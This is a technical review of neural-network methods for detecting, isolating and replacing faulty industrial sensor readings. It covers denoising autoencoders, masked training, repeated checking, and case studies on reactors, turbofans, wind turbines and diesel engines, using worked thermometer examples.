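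The model's loss of accuracy depends on the corruption. If the program alters only one sample in ten, the weights are 1/3.1. A true rise of 3 then becomes 2.90, but a fault of 3 still moves the estimates by 0.97, hardly less than with healthy-only training. Adding sensors reduces both errors. With ten thermometers and the original corruption, the true rise becomes 2.91 and a single fault moves the estimates by only 0.29. But most of that robustness comes from averaging ten readings, since healthy-only training would give 0.30.

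*Learning Dynamics of Linear Denoising Autoencoders* (Pretorius, Kroon and Kamper, 2018) analyses the case where every input receives noise of the same variance. The model shrinks each direction of variation in the healthy data by a factor of λ/(λ + ε), where λ measures the healthy variation in that direction and ε measures the noise. For the direction in which the thermometers vary together, λ = 3 and ε = 1, so the factor is 3/4, which matches the drop from 3 to 2.25.

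Directions with little healthy variation shrink most. With λ = 0.1 and ε = 1, only 9% of the variation remains. This is useful if the small variation is measurement noise, but harmful if it is real, such as a slight load-dependent difference between two bearings. The estimates then omit that difference, so it appears in the residuals of a healthy machine. Pretorius and colleagues therefore recommend tuning the noise level on separate data.

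They also found that adding noise has the same final effect on a linear model as weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, if the penalty is adjusted for each direction. Training with noise reached that result in fewer steps. So in the linear case, training on corrupted inputs doesn't teach the model anything specific about faults.

### Why a nonlinear model can do better

The linear solution depends on the corruption only through its covariance matrix D. An error of variance 3 on one of three sensors, chosen at random, gives the same D as independent errors of variance 1 on all three, and therefore the same weights. The two problems are very different because the other two sensors still agree when only one is wrong, but a linear model cannot use that agreement.

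A nonlinear model can remove a sensor fault completely while leaving healthy readings unchanged. Suppose three sensors measure the same temperature, and training corrupted only one sensor at a time. If the readings are (3, 0, 0), a true temperature of 3 would require two sensors to be wrong by the same amount, which never happened in training. The only remaining explanation is a true temperature of 0 with an error in sensor 1, so the best output is (0, 0, 0). If the readings are (3, 3, 3), the best output is (3, 3, 3). The ideal model therefore behaves like a median, which ignores a single outlier of any size but follows a change that all the sensors share.

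Whether a network learns to compare sensor readings with one another depends on the kind of corruption used in training. If the program adds Gaussian noise to all three sensors at once, and the healthy temperature also has a Gaussian distribution, the best possible output is still the linear one with weights of 1/4, however large or well trained the network is. If the program instead adds large errors to a few sensors, the network can reduce its training error by comparing readings.

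Like the robust distance in the previous section, the median fails when two of the three sensors share the same error. Training examples with two equal faults would not help, because the readings alone do not show which sensors are right.

This ambiguity can also produce an estimate that no healthy machine would match. In the earlier pump example, a plant runs either pump A or pump B, and both flow meters now read 5. Either meter could be wrong, so the true flows are (5, 0) or (0, 5). If the two are equally likely, the output with the smallest expected squared error is their average, (2.5, 2.5). Both residuals are 2.5, so the system detects a fault that the linear model in that example missed completely. It still cannot identify the faulty meter, and its replacement values correspond to both pumps running at half flow. Bengio and colleagues point out that a model may need to represent several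 separate possibilities to capture the data fully. A further measurement, such as the power drawn by each pump, would be a simpler way to identify the faulty meter.

### Robust training in the 1990s

Vincent and colleagues trace the idea of training an autoencoder to remove noise back to two works from 1987, one of them Yann LeCun's doctoral thesis.

In process monitoring, most later work builds on the autoassociative neural network, which Mark Kramer described in papers from 1991 and 1992. *Review of On-Line Monitoring Techniques for NPP Instrument Channels* (Ma, 2007) describes it as extending principal component analysis to nonlinear relationships. The network has five layers, with a "mapping" layer between the input and the bottleneck and a "demapping" layer between the bottleneck and the output. The mapping layer matters for robustness because an encoder that only computes a weighted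 sum cannot act like a median.

Kramer also proposed training the network to withstand faulty inputs. Mattern, Jaw and colleagues explain his idea with three thermometers in *Using Neural Networks for Sensor Validation* (NASA, 1998). If one reading differs from the average of the other two by more than a threshold, its weight should drop to zero, and the network should use only the other two. The network then detects, isolates and accommodates the fault in a single step. However, the weight has to change abruptly at the threshold, and a network needs long training to approximate such a sharp change. Mattern and colleagues note that in a case this simple, programming the rule directly is often easier.

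At the University of Tennessee, J. Wesley Hines and his colleagues applied the network to real reactors. *Use of Autoassociative Neural Networks for Signal Validation* (Hines, Uhrig and Wrest, 1998) combines the five-layer design with rules for choosing the inputs, a method for retuning the network and what they called a robust training paradigm. According to Ma, the tests covered 22 sensors at the Crystal River 3 nuclear plant in Florida and 56 at the High Flux Isotope Reactor in Oak Ridge. At both sites, Hines, Uhrig and Wrest could detect drifts of about 0.5% of an instrument's full range.

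In *Automated neural network-based instrument validation system*, a dissertation that Hines supervised, Xu (2000) applied neural networks to a fossil-fuel power plant and got less favourable results. The average detectable drift was about 2.5% for instruments in the boiler system and 1% in the turbine system, and the method could monitor only about 74% of the plant's instruments. Because the sensors and test conditions differed, these figures do not show how much robust training contributed to the 0.5%.

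Hines and his colleagues also reported that an output showed "virtually no change" when the corresponding input was faulty, meaning its auto-sensitivity was close to zero. *Use of Autoassociative Neural Networks for Sensor Diagnostics* (Najafi, 2003) could not reproduce this. In Najafi's network, one bad input affected all the outputs, so the residuals showed that there was a fault but not where it was. Najafi suspected an error or an unreported assumption in the earlier work. The training may also explain the discrepancy, since Najafi describes the ordinary method of matching outputs to inputs, which would be expected to let a fault in one input affect other outputs.

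Najafi left the network unchanged and added a search. The program varies each input in turn over its whole range, holding the others fixed, and finds the value that minimizes the sum of squared residuals. If changing one sensor's reading brings the sum close to zero, that sensor is probably faulty, and the value found replaces its reading.

The search works on the three-thermometer example even with healthy-only training. For the readings (3, 0, 0), changing sensor 1 to 0 brings the sum to zero, while changing only sensor 2 or only sensor 3 cannot bring it below 4.5. Najafi tested the method on data from a simulated chiller, with drifts and sudden offsets in one sensor. It identified and corrected the faults at low noise levels, but it performed worse when noise reached 10% to 20%. The search also has to run every time the system checks the sensors, whereas a network trained on corrupted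 inputs does that work during training.

### NASA's turbofan study

Mattern and colleagues give the most detailed account of robust training from this period. They used a simulated turbofan aircraft engine. Their network took seven measurements: the speeds of the fan and the core rotor, two pressures, a pressure difference, a temperature and the fuel flow. Its layers had 7, 10, 4, 10 and 7 units, with 251 weights and biases in all. They wanted estimates within 4% of the true values.

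The healthy data came from running the simulation at 1,260 steady operating points with different thrust settings, altitudes, speeds and air temperatures. The researchers first trained the network on these data so that it quickly learned the normal relationships between the measurements. Then they added a random error to one sensor in each set of readings and trained the network to output the original values. Training went better when the faulty sensor varied at random within the training set. It also helped to freeze the first-layer weights attached to the faulty sensor while adjusting the others, because otherwise the network could learn to ignore that sensor entirely.

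The network was tested inside the engine's control loop, where a sensor fault can change how the engine runs. In one test, the fan-speed sensor slowly drifted downwards. The controller added fuel to hold the measured speed constant, so the actual fan speed rose. When the reading and the network's estimate differed by 1,000 rpm, the system switched to the estimate and the engine slowed down again. The estimate was still off by about 100 rpm at a nominal speed of 7,000 rpm. With a threshold of 500 rpm, the system took about four seconds to detect a faster upward drift. After a sudden large error in the core-speed sensor, the system switched to the estimate at once and the controller recovered in about two seconds.

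In these tests, the estimates were good enough to keep a simulated engine running. But the threshold of 1,000 rpm, about 14% of the nominal speed, was far too high to detect the small drifts that matter in nuclear plants.

The training set had 1,260 examples for each combination of sensor and simulated fault, and training often took more than 24 hours on a Pentium PC. Results depended strongly on the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights), and Mattern and colleagues wrote that the work "required an experienced hand". They concluded that the method needed a faster training procedure. Training time is largely no longer a problem for networks this small on modern computers, but engineers still have to choose which faults to simulate and how large to make them.

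### Denoising autoencoders

In 2008, Vincent and colleagues revived corrupted-input training for a different purpose, initializing deep networks. These networks were then hard to train from random starting weights, so researchers often used autoencoders to set the weights one layer at a time. Vincent and colleagues set a random fraction of each input to zero and trained the autoencoder to restore the original. They called this model a denoising autoencoder and expected the task to force the network to learn how the parts of an input depend on one another.

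"Extracting and Composing Robust Features with Denoising Autoencoders" compares ordinary and denoising autoencoders for pretraining networks with three hidden layers on eight image classification tasks. Denoising clearly reduced the classification error in six of them. The error fell from 3.46% to 2.80% for plain handwritten digits and from 23.00% to 16.68% for digits on photographic backgrounds. It barely changed for rotated digits and rose slightly for convex shapes, from 18.41% to 19.06%. The best fraction of pixels to delete ranged from 10% to 40%, depending on the task.

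Vincent and colleagues distinguish deleting pixels from adding the small noise that earlier researchers had used to make networks smoother. Deleting a pixel removes all information about its value, so the network has to infer it from the other pixels. Accommodating a failed sensor requires the same kind of inference, although Vincent and colleagues did not study sensors or anomaly detection.

Shaheryar, Yin and colleagues (2016), in *A Denoising Based Autoassociative Model for Robust Sensor Monitoring*, argue that autoassociative networks can generalise poorly and that their training can get stuck in inferior solutions. They prepared a deeper network layer by layer with denoising autoencoders, using corruption designed for sensor data. They also used dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training. They compared their network with Kramer's five-layer network on data from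 a nuclear plant's pressurized water reactor, measuring accuracy, auto-sensitivity, spillover and fault detection.

In their follow-up study, *Selection of optimal denoising-based regularization hyper-parameters for performance improvement* (2018), Shaheryar, Yin and colleagues examined how the type and level of the training noise affect these measures. This time they used simulators of a reactor's steam supply system and of a chemical plant, so that noise in real sensors would not distort the comparison. Layer-by-layer training made the model more robust overall, but the team stress that it is difficult to optimise auto-sensitivity, cross-sensitivity and fault detection at the same time.

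## Can hiding sensors during training let one model find and replace the faulty one?

A model that never receives a sensor's reading cannot copy an error in it. Virtual sensors rely on this, but checking 12 sensors this way requires training 12 models. Fu and Yan, researchers at the turbine manufacturer GE Vernova, train a single network instead. They hide a random selection of sensors in each training example, and the network learns to estimate the hidden ones.

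The idea comes from language models that learn by filling in hidden words. Fu and Xue (2022), in *MAD*, had already applied it to industrial recordings, but they hid the readings of every sensor at 15% of the time steps. A constant bias would remain in the network's input at the other time steps. Fu and Yan instead hide all of a sensor's readings in the stretch of data that the network receives.

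### Training with hidden sensors

The training program cuts a healthy recording into short windows, for example of ten seconds. For each batch of windows it draws a random number of sensors to hide, at least one and at most a fifth of the total. It then picks that many sensors at random in each window and overwrites their readings with random values from each sensor's normal range. If M is the set of hidden sensors and c(x) the altered window, training minimizes the average of

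Σᵢ∈M (fᵢ(c(x)) − xᵢ)².

This is the corrupted-input loss from before, except that only the hidden sensors count.

The value that replaces a hidden reading matters because zero is a meaningful reading for many sensors. A flow meter on a stopped pump reads zero, so a network that received zeros for hidden sensors could confuse a hidden meter with a stopped pump. Language models avoid this problem by using a special symbol for a hidden word, but Fu and Xue point out that continuous measurements have no such symbol.

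The loss includes only the errors on hidden sensors, so the network can't lower it by copying its inputs. Like other models trained on corrupted inputs, it needs no bottleneck, so Fu and Yan can use any network that handles sequences. They can also supply extra measurements, which the program never hides and uses only to help with the estimates.

They hide at most a fifth of the sensors because they expect most faults to affect a single sensor, and because the task becomes harder as more readings disappear. A plant therefore needs at least five sensors for the program to hide one, and ten for it to hide two. With five to nine sensors, training never includes an example where one sensor must be estimated while another is also unreliable.

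### Checking the sensors one by one

In use, the program goes through the sensors in a fixed order. It hides sensor 1, estimates it from the others and averages the size of the residual over the window. If the average exceeds that sensor's threshold, the program flags the sensor and overwrites its readings with the estimates. Then it moves on to sensor 2. One network performs detection, isolation and accommodation, but it must run once per sensor.

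Fu and Yan argue that masked training avoids the out-of-distribution problem of healthy-only models, because the network has learned to cope with bad readings. This is true when the program hides the faulty sensor, because all the visible readings are then healthy and the input looks like a training example. But when the program checks any other sensor, the faulty reading is still visible. The network has learned to handle that only if training hid several sensors at once, and even then the random filler used in training may look very different from a real fault such as a slow drift.

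### Results on an industrial test bed

Fu and Yan first compared their model with two alternatives on data from HAI, a test bed for industrial control systems. Shin, Lee and colleagues explain in *HAI 1.0* that a simulator links the test bed's three physical control systems, which are for a turbine, a boiler and a water treatment plant. The program hid only four of the 59 measurements in the data: two pressures and two temperatures in the boiler process. It used the other 55 as additional information.

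Fu and Yan trained the models on one healthy recording and tested them on another, to which they added either 0.2 bar to one pressure or 1 °C to one temperature. They used the ROC AUC to measure how well the residuals separated the altered data from the original. The ROC AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen faulty sample gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

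| Model | Pressure bias of 0.2 bar | Temperature bias of 1 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Masked | 0.630 | 0.900 |
| Regression (forecasts current readings from past ones) | 0.541 | 0.226 |
| Autoencoder | 0.593 | 0.734 |

The masked model did best on both faults, but its score of 0.630 is modest. In more than a third of comparisons, it rated the sample with the biased pressure reading as healthier than the one without.

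The regression model's score of 0.226 is stranger, because it means that faulty data looked more normal than healthy data about 77% of the time. A bias too small to notice would give a score near 0.5, so Fu and Yan's suggestion that the bias may have been too small for this model doesn't explain the result. The 1 °C bias is also half the range of this sensor's readings, which run from 34.7 to 36.7 °C. More likely, the model's forecasts were already too high on the second recording. If a healthy reading is 0.8 °C below the forecast, adding 1 °C leaves it only 0.2 °C above, and the residual shrinks. Reversing the regression model's ranking would give 0.774, better than the autoencoder. The low score therefore probably reflects a mismatch between the two recordings, and is poor evidence for masking.

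The comparison with the autoencoder is also weak, because the models differed in more than masking. The masked and regression models both used a small Transformer (a type of network that weighs the relevance of each part of its input to the others), while the autoencoder was a much simpler network with only two numbers in its bottleneck. Its lower scores could come from the lack of masking, the simpler architecture or the narrow bottleneck. Training the same Transformer as an ordinary denoising model, or a separate virtual sensor for each of the four measurements, would have given a more informative comparison. The experiment also tested only detection, so it does not show how often the masked model would have identified the faulty sensor.

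### Results on wind turbine loads

Fu and Yan tested accommodation on data from GE's offshore wind turbines. Directly measuring the bending load that wind puts on the root of each blade is expensive and unreliable, so GE estimates it from 12 proximity sensors, four per blade, and from the rotor's speed and position and the pitch of the blades. A separate model turns these readings into six loads, two per blade.

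The masked model was a small recurrent network, which processes readings in sequence and retains information from earlier ones. Fu and Yan trained it on 1.6 million healthy samples. They then simulated a bias, a drift and added noise separately on one sensor of blade 1, and a simultaneous bias on two sensors of blades 1 and 3. The residuals rose visibly in all four cases.

Without correction, the bias faults raised the mean squared error of the load estimates by 349% to 1,099%, depending on the load. After the masked model replaced the faulty readings, it was only 6% to 20% higher than with healthy sensors. Squaring exaggerates the increase, since a squared error 12 times as large corresponds to a typical error about 3.5 times as large, but the correction removed most of the increase by either measure.

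The largest increases were on blade 2, which had no faulty sensor in any of the tests. The load model uses all 12 proximity readings for every blade, so one bad reading also distorted its estimates for blades whose sensors were working. Replacing a bad reading before it reaches such a model protects everything calculated from that reading. The masked model needed 9.2 milliseconds on an office computer, which fits within the 40 milliseconds between the turbine's measurements.

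These results are good evidence that the network can estimate a missing proximity sensor's readings, but weaker evidence that it can find the faulty sensor. Fu and Yan show residual plots but don't report how often the network identified the faulty sensor correctly, and they did not run a competing method on the turbine data.

### Why the healthy sensors still look wrong

Hiding a sensor reduces its auto-sensitivity to zero because its reading cannot affect its own estimate, but the reading can still affect the other sensors' estimates. In the three-thermometer example, where the true value is 0 and sensor 1 reads 3, the natural way to estimate a hidden thermometer is to average the other two.

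| | Autoencoder | Each sensor estimated from the other two |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1.5, 1.5 |
| Residuals | 2, −1, −1 | 3, −1.5, −1.5 |
| Auto-sensitivity | 1/3 | 0 |
| Cross-sensitivity | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Accommodation is now perfect, since the estimate for sensor 1 is 0. Isolation is no easier. The faulty sensor's residual is still only twice the size of the false ones, because every residual has grown by the same factor of 1.5. For n thermometers,

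reading − average of the others = n/(n − 1) × (reading − average of all).

Measurement noise in the residuals also grows by this factor, so engineers would have to raise the alarm limits to match, and detection does not improve either.

A nonlinear network cannot fix this with three thermometers. To check sensor 2, the program hides it, which leaves one reading of 3 and one of 0, with no way to tell which is right. The median-like model of the previous section could use all three readings, so the two correct ones could override the faulty one. With four thermometers, three would remain visible, and a network trained with several sensors hidden could learn to follow the majority.

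The example also slightly understates the benefit of the masked approach, because the sensors in it are interchangeable. In practice, a reconstruction model may copy one sensor far more than the others. In the nuclear plant tests, for example, the model hid most of any fault in one pressurizer sensor. Estimating that sensor from the others would restore its full residual.

### The order of checking

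The program replaces a flagged reading immediately, so an early mistake affects every later check. Suppose each thermometer has an alarm limit of 1, and the readings are again 3, 0 and 0.

If the program starts with sensor 1, it computes a residual of 3 and replaces the reading with 0. The other two sensors' readings then match their estimates, and all three values are correct.

Suppose it starts with sensor 2 instead. The estimate is 1.5, the average of 3 and 0, so the program flags a healthy sensor and changes its reading from 0 to 1.5. The estimate for sensor 1, which comes next, is now 0.75, so the program flags it and replaces 3 with 0.75. The estimate for sensor 3 is then 1.125, which is also over the limit.

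| Order of checking | Sensors flagged | Final values |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 2, 1, 3 | all three | 0.75, 1.5, 1.125 |
| 2, 3, 1 | all three | 1.875, 1.5, 2.25 |

Raising the limit to 2 would prevent these errors, but only for a fault of this size. A fault of 6 would produce false residuals of 3, which exceed the new limit. Adding sensors also helps. If the model weighted 12 thermometers equally, a fault in one would shift each of the other estimates by only 1/11 of the fault's size. But a model for real machinery may rely heavily on one or two closely related sensors, and a large share of their errors would then pass into its estimates.

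When more than one sensor is flagged, Fu and Yan advise hiding all the flagged sensors and recalculating. That would not help in this example, because even residuals calculated from the original readings put all three thermometers over the limit of 1, and hiding all three would leave nothing to calculate from.

### Hiding the worst sensor and checking again

A safer procedure calculates every residual before changing anything, hides only the sensor with the largest residual, and then checks the rest again. With readings of 3, 0 and 0, it hides sensor 1. Sensors 2 and 3 then agree, so their residuals fall to zero.

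The procedure can also find several faults. Suppose five thermometers should all read 0, but sensors 1 and 2 read 3.

| Hidden so far | Residual, sensor 1 | Residual, sensor 2 | Residual, each healthy sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.25 | 2.25 | −1.5 |
| Sensor 1 | hidden | 3 | −1 |
| Sensors 1 and 2 | hidden | hidden | 0 |

Hiding the first faulty sensor makes the second stand out more clearly and reduces the false residuals. The program should also calculate replacement values only at the end, because the first-pass estimate for sensor 1 still includes the error in sensor 2. That estimate is 0.75 on the first pass and 0 on the last.

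Repeating the search, however, requires training with more sensors hidden. To check one sensor while two others are hidden, the network has to work with three missing. Training hides at most a fifth of the sensors, which means no more than two of the turbine's 12 proximity sensors. After finding a second fault, the program would be using the network with more sensors missing than it was trained to handle.

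Like the median and the robust distance, the procedure fails if most of the thermometers share the same error, because it then hides the healthy ones and the remaining readings agree. When many sensors look faulty, Fu and Yan recommend raising an alarm and investigating rather than trying to replace them all.

### Experiments with repeated checking

Repeated checking does not require masked training. *A scalable algorithm for identifying multiple sensor faults using disentangled RNNs* (Haldimann, Guerriero and colleagues, 2019) used it with a recurrent network trained only on healthy data from eight sensors at a petrochemical plant. The program starts with the sensor that has the largest residual, replaces its readings with corrected values and runs the network again. If the overall residual falls, the sensor stays on the list of suspected faulty sensors. If not, the program undoes the change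 and tries the sensor with the next largest residual.

They tested it by adding offsets of 5% to 30% to two or three sensors at a time. They scored each result by dividing the number of sensors correctly identified as faulty by the number that were faulty, identified as faulty, or both. The average score was 83%, even though faults of this size were undetectable in one of the eight sensors.

Starting with the largest residual is risky because it may belong to a healthy sensor. *Sensor Fault Detection and Isolation in Autonomous Nonlinear Systems (2023)* warns that this can happen in neural networks whose outputs each depend on several sensors. When Haldimann and colleagues added an offset to one sensor at the plant, a healthy sensor had a larger residual until the offset reached about 15%. They lowered this threshold to about 5% by penalizing correlations between the network's estimates during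 training. But the penalty made the network worse at detection, so they used one network to detect faults and another to isolate them. A single model used for every task may therefore do some of them less well.

*Tureis* (Borhani, Andalibi and Asgari, 2026) combines repeated checking with masked training for smart homes, whose sensors include motion detectors, door contacts and thermometers. A small Transformer learns to estimate the readings of randomly hidden sensors over five-minute windows. In use, all the sensors are visible at first. When a sensor's smoothed residual exceeds the highest value seen in 100 hours of healthy data, the program hides that sensor in every later window and continues with the rest.

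In tests on five homes, Borhani and colleagues simulated up to five faults at once. They measured how well each method identified the faulty sensors using the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged sensors that were faulty with the share of faulty sensors that were flagged. With several faults, Tureis scored 17.6% higher than ThingsDND and 35.4% higher than DICE, two earlier methods. With one fault, it scored 7.6% and 25.0% higher. The lead may be wider with several faults because Tureis hides flagged sensors, or because the earlier methods were designed for a single fault and had to be adapted. The researchers did not test Tureis without the repeated hiding, so how much the hiding contributes is unknown.

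Two features of Tureis limit what it shows about industrial monitoring. First, it reduces each minute of a numerical sensor's data to four yes-or-no values, which describe how often the sensor reported and how sharply its readings changed. A constant bias alters none of these values once it has begun, and Borhani and colleagues did not test one. Second, training marks hidden sensors with a learned symbol, so the network can tell them from visible ones. Training counts errors only on the hidden sensors, but Tureis looks for faults using the network's output for visible ones. The results suggest that this works in practice, but the training does not guarantee it. Fu and Yan avoid the problem by hiding each sensor before they check it.

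### Testing a replacement before accepting it

Clues other than the largest residual may also identify the faulty sensor. Dahiya and Gupta (2026), in *Sensor Diagnosis for Fuel and Emissions Monitoring in Heavy-Duty Diesel Vehicles*, replace a suspect reading with an estimate and check whether a different sensor then becomes easier to predict. For example, if the intake pressure reading is wrong, correcting it should improve the prediction of air flow. Replacing a correct pressure reading should make little difference to that prediction.

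Their data came from 217 steady operating points of a diesel engine. They simulated faults in five sensors and predicted each sensor from engine speed, torque and the other four. At single operating points, testing replacements identified the faulty sensor in 88.3% of cases, compared with 83.6% for choosing the sensor with the largest residual, scaled by its normal variation. The advantage disappeared when they combined evidence from 20 points at engine speeds absent from training. Among the groups that raised an alarm, testing replacements was right in 96.7% of cases and the largest residual in 97.4%. A linear reconstruction model reached 91.8% and an autoencoder 85.7%, although most of the autoencoders had not fully converged. In this study, predicting each sensor from the others helped identify the faulty one, but testing replacements added little once there was enough data.

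In a separate test, Dahiya and Gupta added an offset to two sensors at the same time. The first sensor identified was one of the faulty pair in 98.7% of cases. Replacing its reading and repeating the search identified both faulty sensors in 86.1% of cases. Deciding when to stop searching was harder, because large residuals remained after the first replacement in nearly all two-fault cases but also in 15.2% of healthy cases.

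They also tried a simulated aircraft engine with 14 sensors. Predicting each sensor from the others identified the faulty sensor in 89.4% of alarms on faulty data, and the replacement values removed 83.3% of the error. But only 36.9% of the faulty readings triggered an alarm. The method caught every fault larger than five standard deviations of the normal prediction error, but fewer than one in ten of those below three.

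Even when a model's estimates are accurate, replacing every reading can add more error than it removes, so it still helps to isolate the faulty sensor first. Dahiya and Gupta calculated the average error in estimates of the diesel engine's carbon dioxide emissions if 1% of operating hours contained a sensor fault. The error was 0.053 kg per hour when all the fuel readings were left alone, 0.009 kg when only those their procedure judged faulty were replaced, and 0.349 kg when all were replaced. Replacing all of them was worst because small estimation errors in the many healthy hours outweighed the faults corrected in the few bad ones.

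## What changes once the faulty sensor is known?

Sometimes engineers already know which sensor is faulty. A technician may have found a loose thermocouple, or a reading may be stuck at a temperature the machine could never reach. The monitoring model still needs a value for every sensor, so the engineers have to decide what to give it in place of the bad reading.

Chesterman and colleagues studied this problem using the data mentioned earlier, roughly 1,000 turbine-years from 136 turbines at four offshore wind farms. The turbines were of three types, with capacities between 3 and 10 megawatts. The sensor faults and the gearbox and generator failures were all real, whereas Fu and Yan had simulated their turbine faults.

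### Deleting implausible readings

A simple remedy is to delete readings that cannot be right. The doctoral thesis *Condition monitoring and failure diagnosis for wind turbines* (Chesterman, 2024) describes two ways to set the limits. One rule deletes a reading if it differs from the median of the whole wind farm by more than the signal's median. For a bearing with a median temperature of 60 °C, this deletes readings more than 60 °C from the farm's median. The other rule uses limits set by hand. These can exclude temperatures below freezing, which components at these sites are very unlikely to reach, and the many readings of exactly 205.0 °C at one wind farm, evidently a default value.

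Neither rule would normally catch a bias of 10 °C. Tighter limits would catch more sensor faults but would also delete correct readings from overheating components, which are the most important readings for detecting failures.

Deleting a reading also leaves a gap, and most models cannot run with one. If engineers discard every hour with a gap and a sensor stays broken for two years, they lose two years of monitoring for the whole turbine. They could train another model without that sensor, but other sensors will fail later. The network for the first wind farm handles 34 signals, which can be present or missing in about 17 billion combinations.

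### Marking the readings to ignore

Chesterman and colleagues instead trained one network that accepts any combination. It receives the readings and a mask, a list of the same length with 1 for each visible reading and 0 for each hidden one. The program also sets the hidden readings to 0. Over many hours, the masks form a mask matrix, with a row for each hour and a column for each signal.

The mask lets the network distinguish a hidden reading from a true zero. Suppose the three thermometers all stand 2 degrees above their training mean, and sensor 1 is hidden. The readings become (0, 2, 2), which could also mean that sensor 1 is exactly at its mean. The mask (0, 1, 1) removes the ambiguity, and the network can average only the visible readings:

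estimate = (m₁x₁ + m₂x₂ + m₃x₃) / (m₁ + m₂ + m₃) = 4/2 = 2.

Without the mask, averaging all three readings would give 1.33. A linear network could not use the mask this way, because the weight of each visible reading has to rise from 1/3 to 1/2 when one sensor disappears, and a linear network's weights are fixed. The mask could only add a constant to the output.

*Fault-tolerant shallow recurrent decoders for sparse sensing with missing sensor measurements* (Pasqual, Tomasetto and colleagues, 2026) compares four ways of giving a Transformer a mask that marks which measurements are missing. The Transformer reconstructs a whole physical field from a few sensors. The methods were tested on one synthetic problem and three real ones in hydrodynamics and ocean modelling. The masked Transformers did better than standard methods of filling the gaps, such as inserting the sensor's mean or its last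 available value.

In the wind turbine study, the team hid a random half of the values during training, while Fu and Yan's method hides at most a fifth of the sensors. The network processes each hour separately, so it cannot use the previous hour's readings to recover a hidden one. The team trained 200 such networks for each wind farm, each with new random starting weights, new masks and a new random resample of the training data (bootstrapping). The spread of the networks' estimates shows how much the result depends on chance in training.

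### Training on the visible readings

Training minimizes the average of

Σᵢ mᵢ (fᵢ(x, m) − xᵢ)²,

where x now holds the readings with the hidden ones set to 0. Because mᵢ is 0 for a hidden sensor, only errors on visible sensors count. Fu and Yan's loss does the opposite and counts only the hidden ones. Their network learns to fill in a missing sensor, while this one learns to keep the other estimates right without it.

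The estimate for a hidden sensor may still be good, because the network learns how that sensor relates to the others from examples where it is visible. But that estimate is never checked during training, and Chesterman and colleagues left the faulty sensor out of their main comparison. Their study therefore offers little evidence on accommodation (replacing a bad reading).

*NV-Tesseract-AD* (2026), an anomaly detector for industrial data, uses a loss closer to Fu and Yan's. During training, the program withholds some of the available readings, and the model learns to infer them from the rest. Readings missing from the recording itself count in neither the loss nor the anomaly score, so that the detector does not flag a sensor dropout as a machine fault.

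Counting only visible readings lets the network copy its inputs again, so Chesterman and colleagues kept a bottleneck, which Fu and Yan did not need. Their tuning program searched widths from 25% to 75% of the number of signals and selected 68% to 71% for all four wind farms. A linear autoencoder of that width, trained on healthy data, would on average pass about 70% of a sensor's error into the estimate for that sensor. The actual networks are nonlinear and may behave differently, but their bottlenecks are wide enough to allow substantial copying.

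### The same fault, visible and hidden

To see the effect of masking, the team ran the trained networks on the test data twice, once with every sensor visible and once with the known faulty sensors hidden.

On one turbine, the gearbox oil sump sensor suddenly started reading too high. When the networks received its readings, their expected temperature for a nearby gearbox bearing rose, and the bearing's residual turned negative. On another turbine, a bearing sensor read too low, so the expected temperatures for related sensors fell and their residuals rose. In both cases, hiding the faulty sensor from the networks returned the other residuals to their usual level.

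Both kinds of spillover are harmful, because the team's alarm rule responds only to temperatures above the expected value. A sensor that reads too low can make healthy components look overheated, while one that reads too high can hide real damage. For example, if a bearing is 5 °C too hot but a faulty oil sensor raises its expected temperature by 6 °C, the residual is −1 °C and the alarm isn't triggered.

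Training with half their inputs hidden did not protect the networks from a false reading that stayed visible. The training examples contained many missing readings but, as far as the team could ensure, no false ones, so nothing in training discouraged the networks from relying on a reading marked as visible.

The averaging formula gives the same result for the three thermometers. Here the true value is 0 and sensor 1 reads 3.

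| | Sensor 1 visible | Sensor 1 hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Readings given to the network | 3, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Mask | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| Estimates for sensors 2 and 3 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Residuals for sensors 2 and 3 | −1, −1 | 0, 0 |

With sensor 1 visible, the estimates match those of the linear autoencoder trained only on healthy data. Hiding the sensor removes the spillover completely, but someone has to change the mask. Corrupted-input training that leaves simulated errors visible differs in this respect because it penalizes the network for following those errors.

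### Twelve sensor faults

The team also compared 12 sensor faults statistically. They chose faults that lasted long enough and had enough healthy data around them. For each fault, they used only the turbine's data from between two major failures, because a replacement part can change the normal temperatures. They divided this data into five-day blocks and calculated six statistics of each healthy sensor's residuals in every block, including the mean, median and standard deviation.

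They then used the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to compare the blocks in which they had hidden a faulty sensor with the rest. The test measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Its p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if both sets of blocks come from the same distribution. They averaged the p-values over the 200 networks and took an average above 0.025 as a sign that masking had worked. Most averages for the gearbox, generator and other components were clearly above this limit, and a few were close to it or slightly below.

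These results are consistent with successful masking, but they do not prove that there is no difference. A fault lasting two months gives only 12 blocks. If these are compared with 60 others, the cumulative distributions have to differ by about 47 percentage points somewhere for the p-value to fall to 0.025. For two bell curves of equal width, that means a shift of about 1.25 standard deviations, and the test could easily miss smaller shifts.

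The published charts can also hide differences between sensors, because they show one average for all the sensors of a component. If seven of eight sensors had p-values near zero and the eighth had 0.4, the average would be 0.05, above the limit.

Chesterman and colleagues point out that none of the few low p-values would count as significant after a Bonferroni correction, which lowers the limit to 0.42% to allow for six tests. But this correction guards against finding differences that do not exist, and here the hoped-for result is no difference, so it makes the test easier to pass. An equivalence test would be better. The team would decide beforehand how large a change in the residuals is acceptable, say 0.5 °C, and then check whether the data rule out anything larger.

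The two turbines described above are more convincing evidence on this point, because both runs used the same networks and data and differed only in the mask. However, they are only two examples.

### When all gearbox signals are missing

The fourth wind farm was a much harder test. All its gearbox signals were missing for more than two years, probably because of a communication failure. That removed seven of the 14 component temperatures. The networks still produced usable estimates for the generator, although the p-values were generally lower than at the other wind farms, and on one turbine the p-value for the mean fell below the limit.

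Training had prepared the networks to some extent for losing all seven gearbox temperatures at once. If the program hides each signal independently with a probability of one half, all seven disappear together in about one training example in 128.

In *Replies to comments RC1*, a published response to one of the journal's referees, Chesterman interprets the lower p-values as some loss of performance. That may be right, but a p-value also depends on the amount of data. Two years contain about 146 five-day blocks, so the test can detect much smaller changes than it can for a two-month fault. The size of the change in degrees would measure the loss better.

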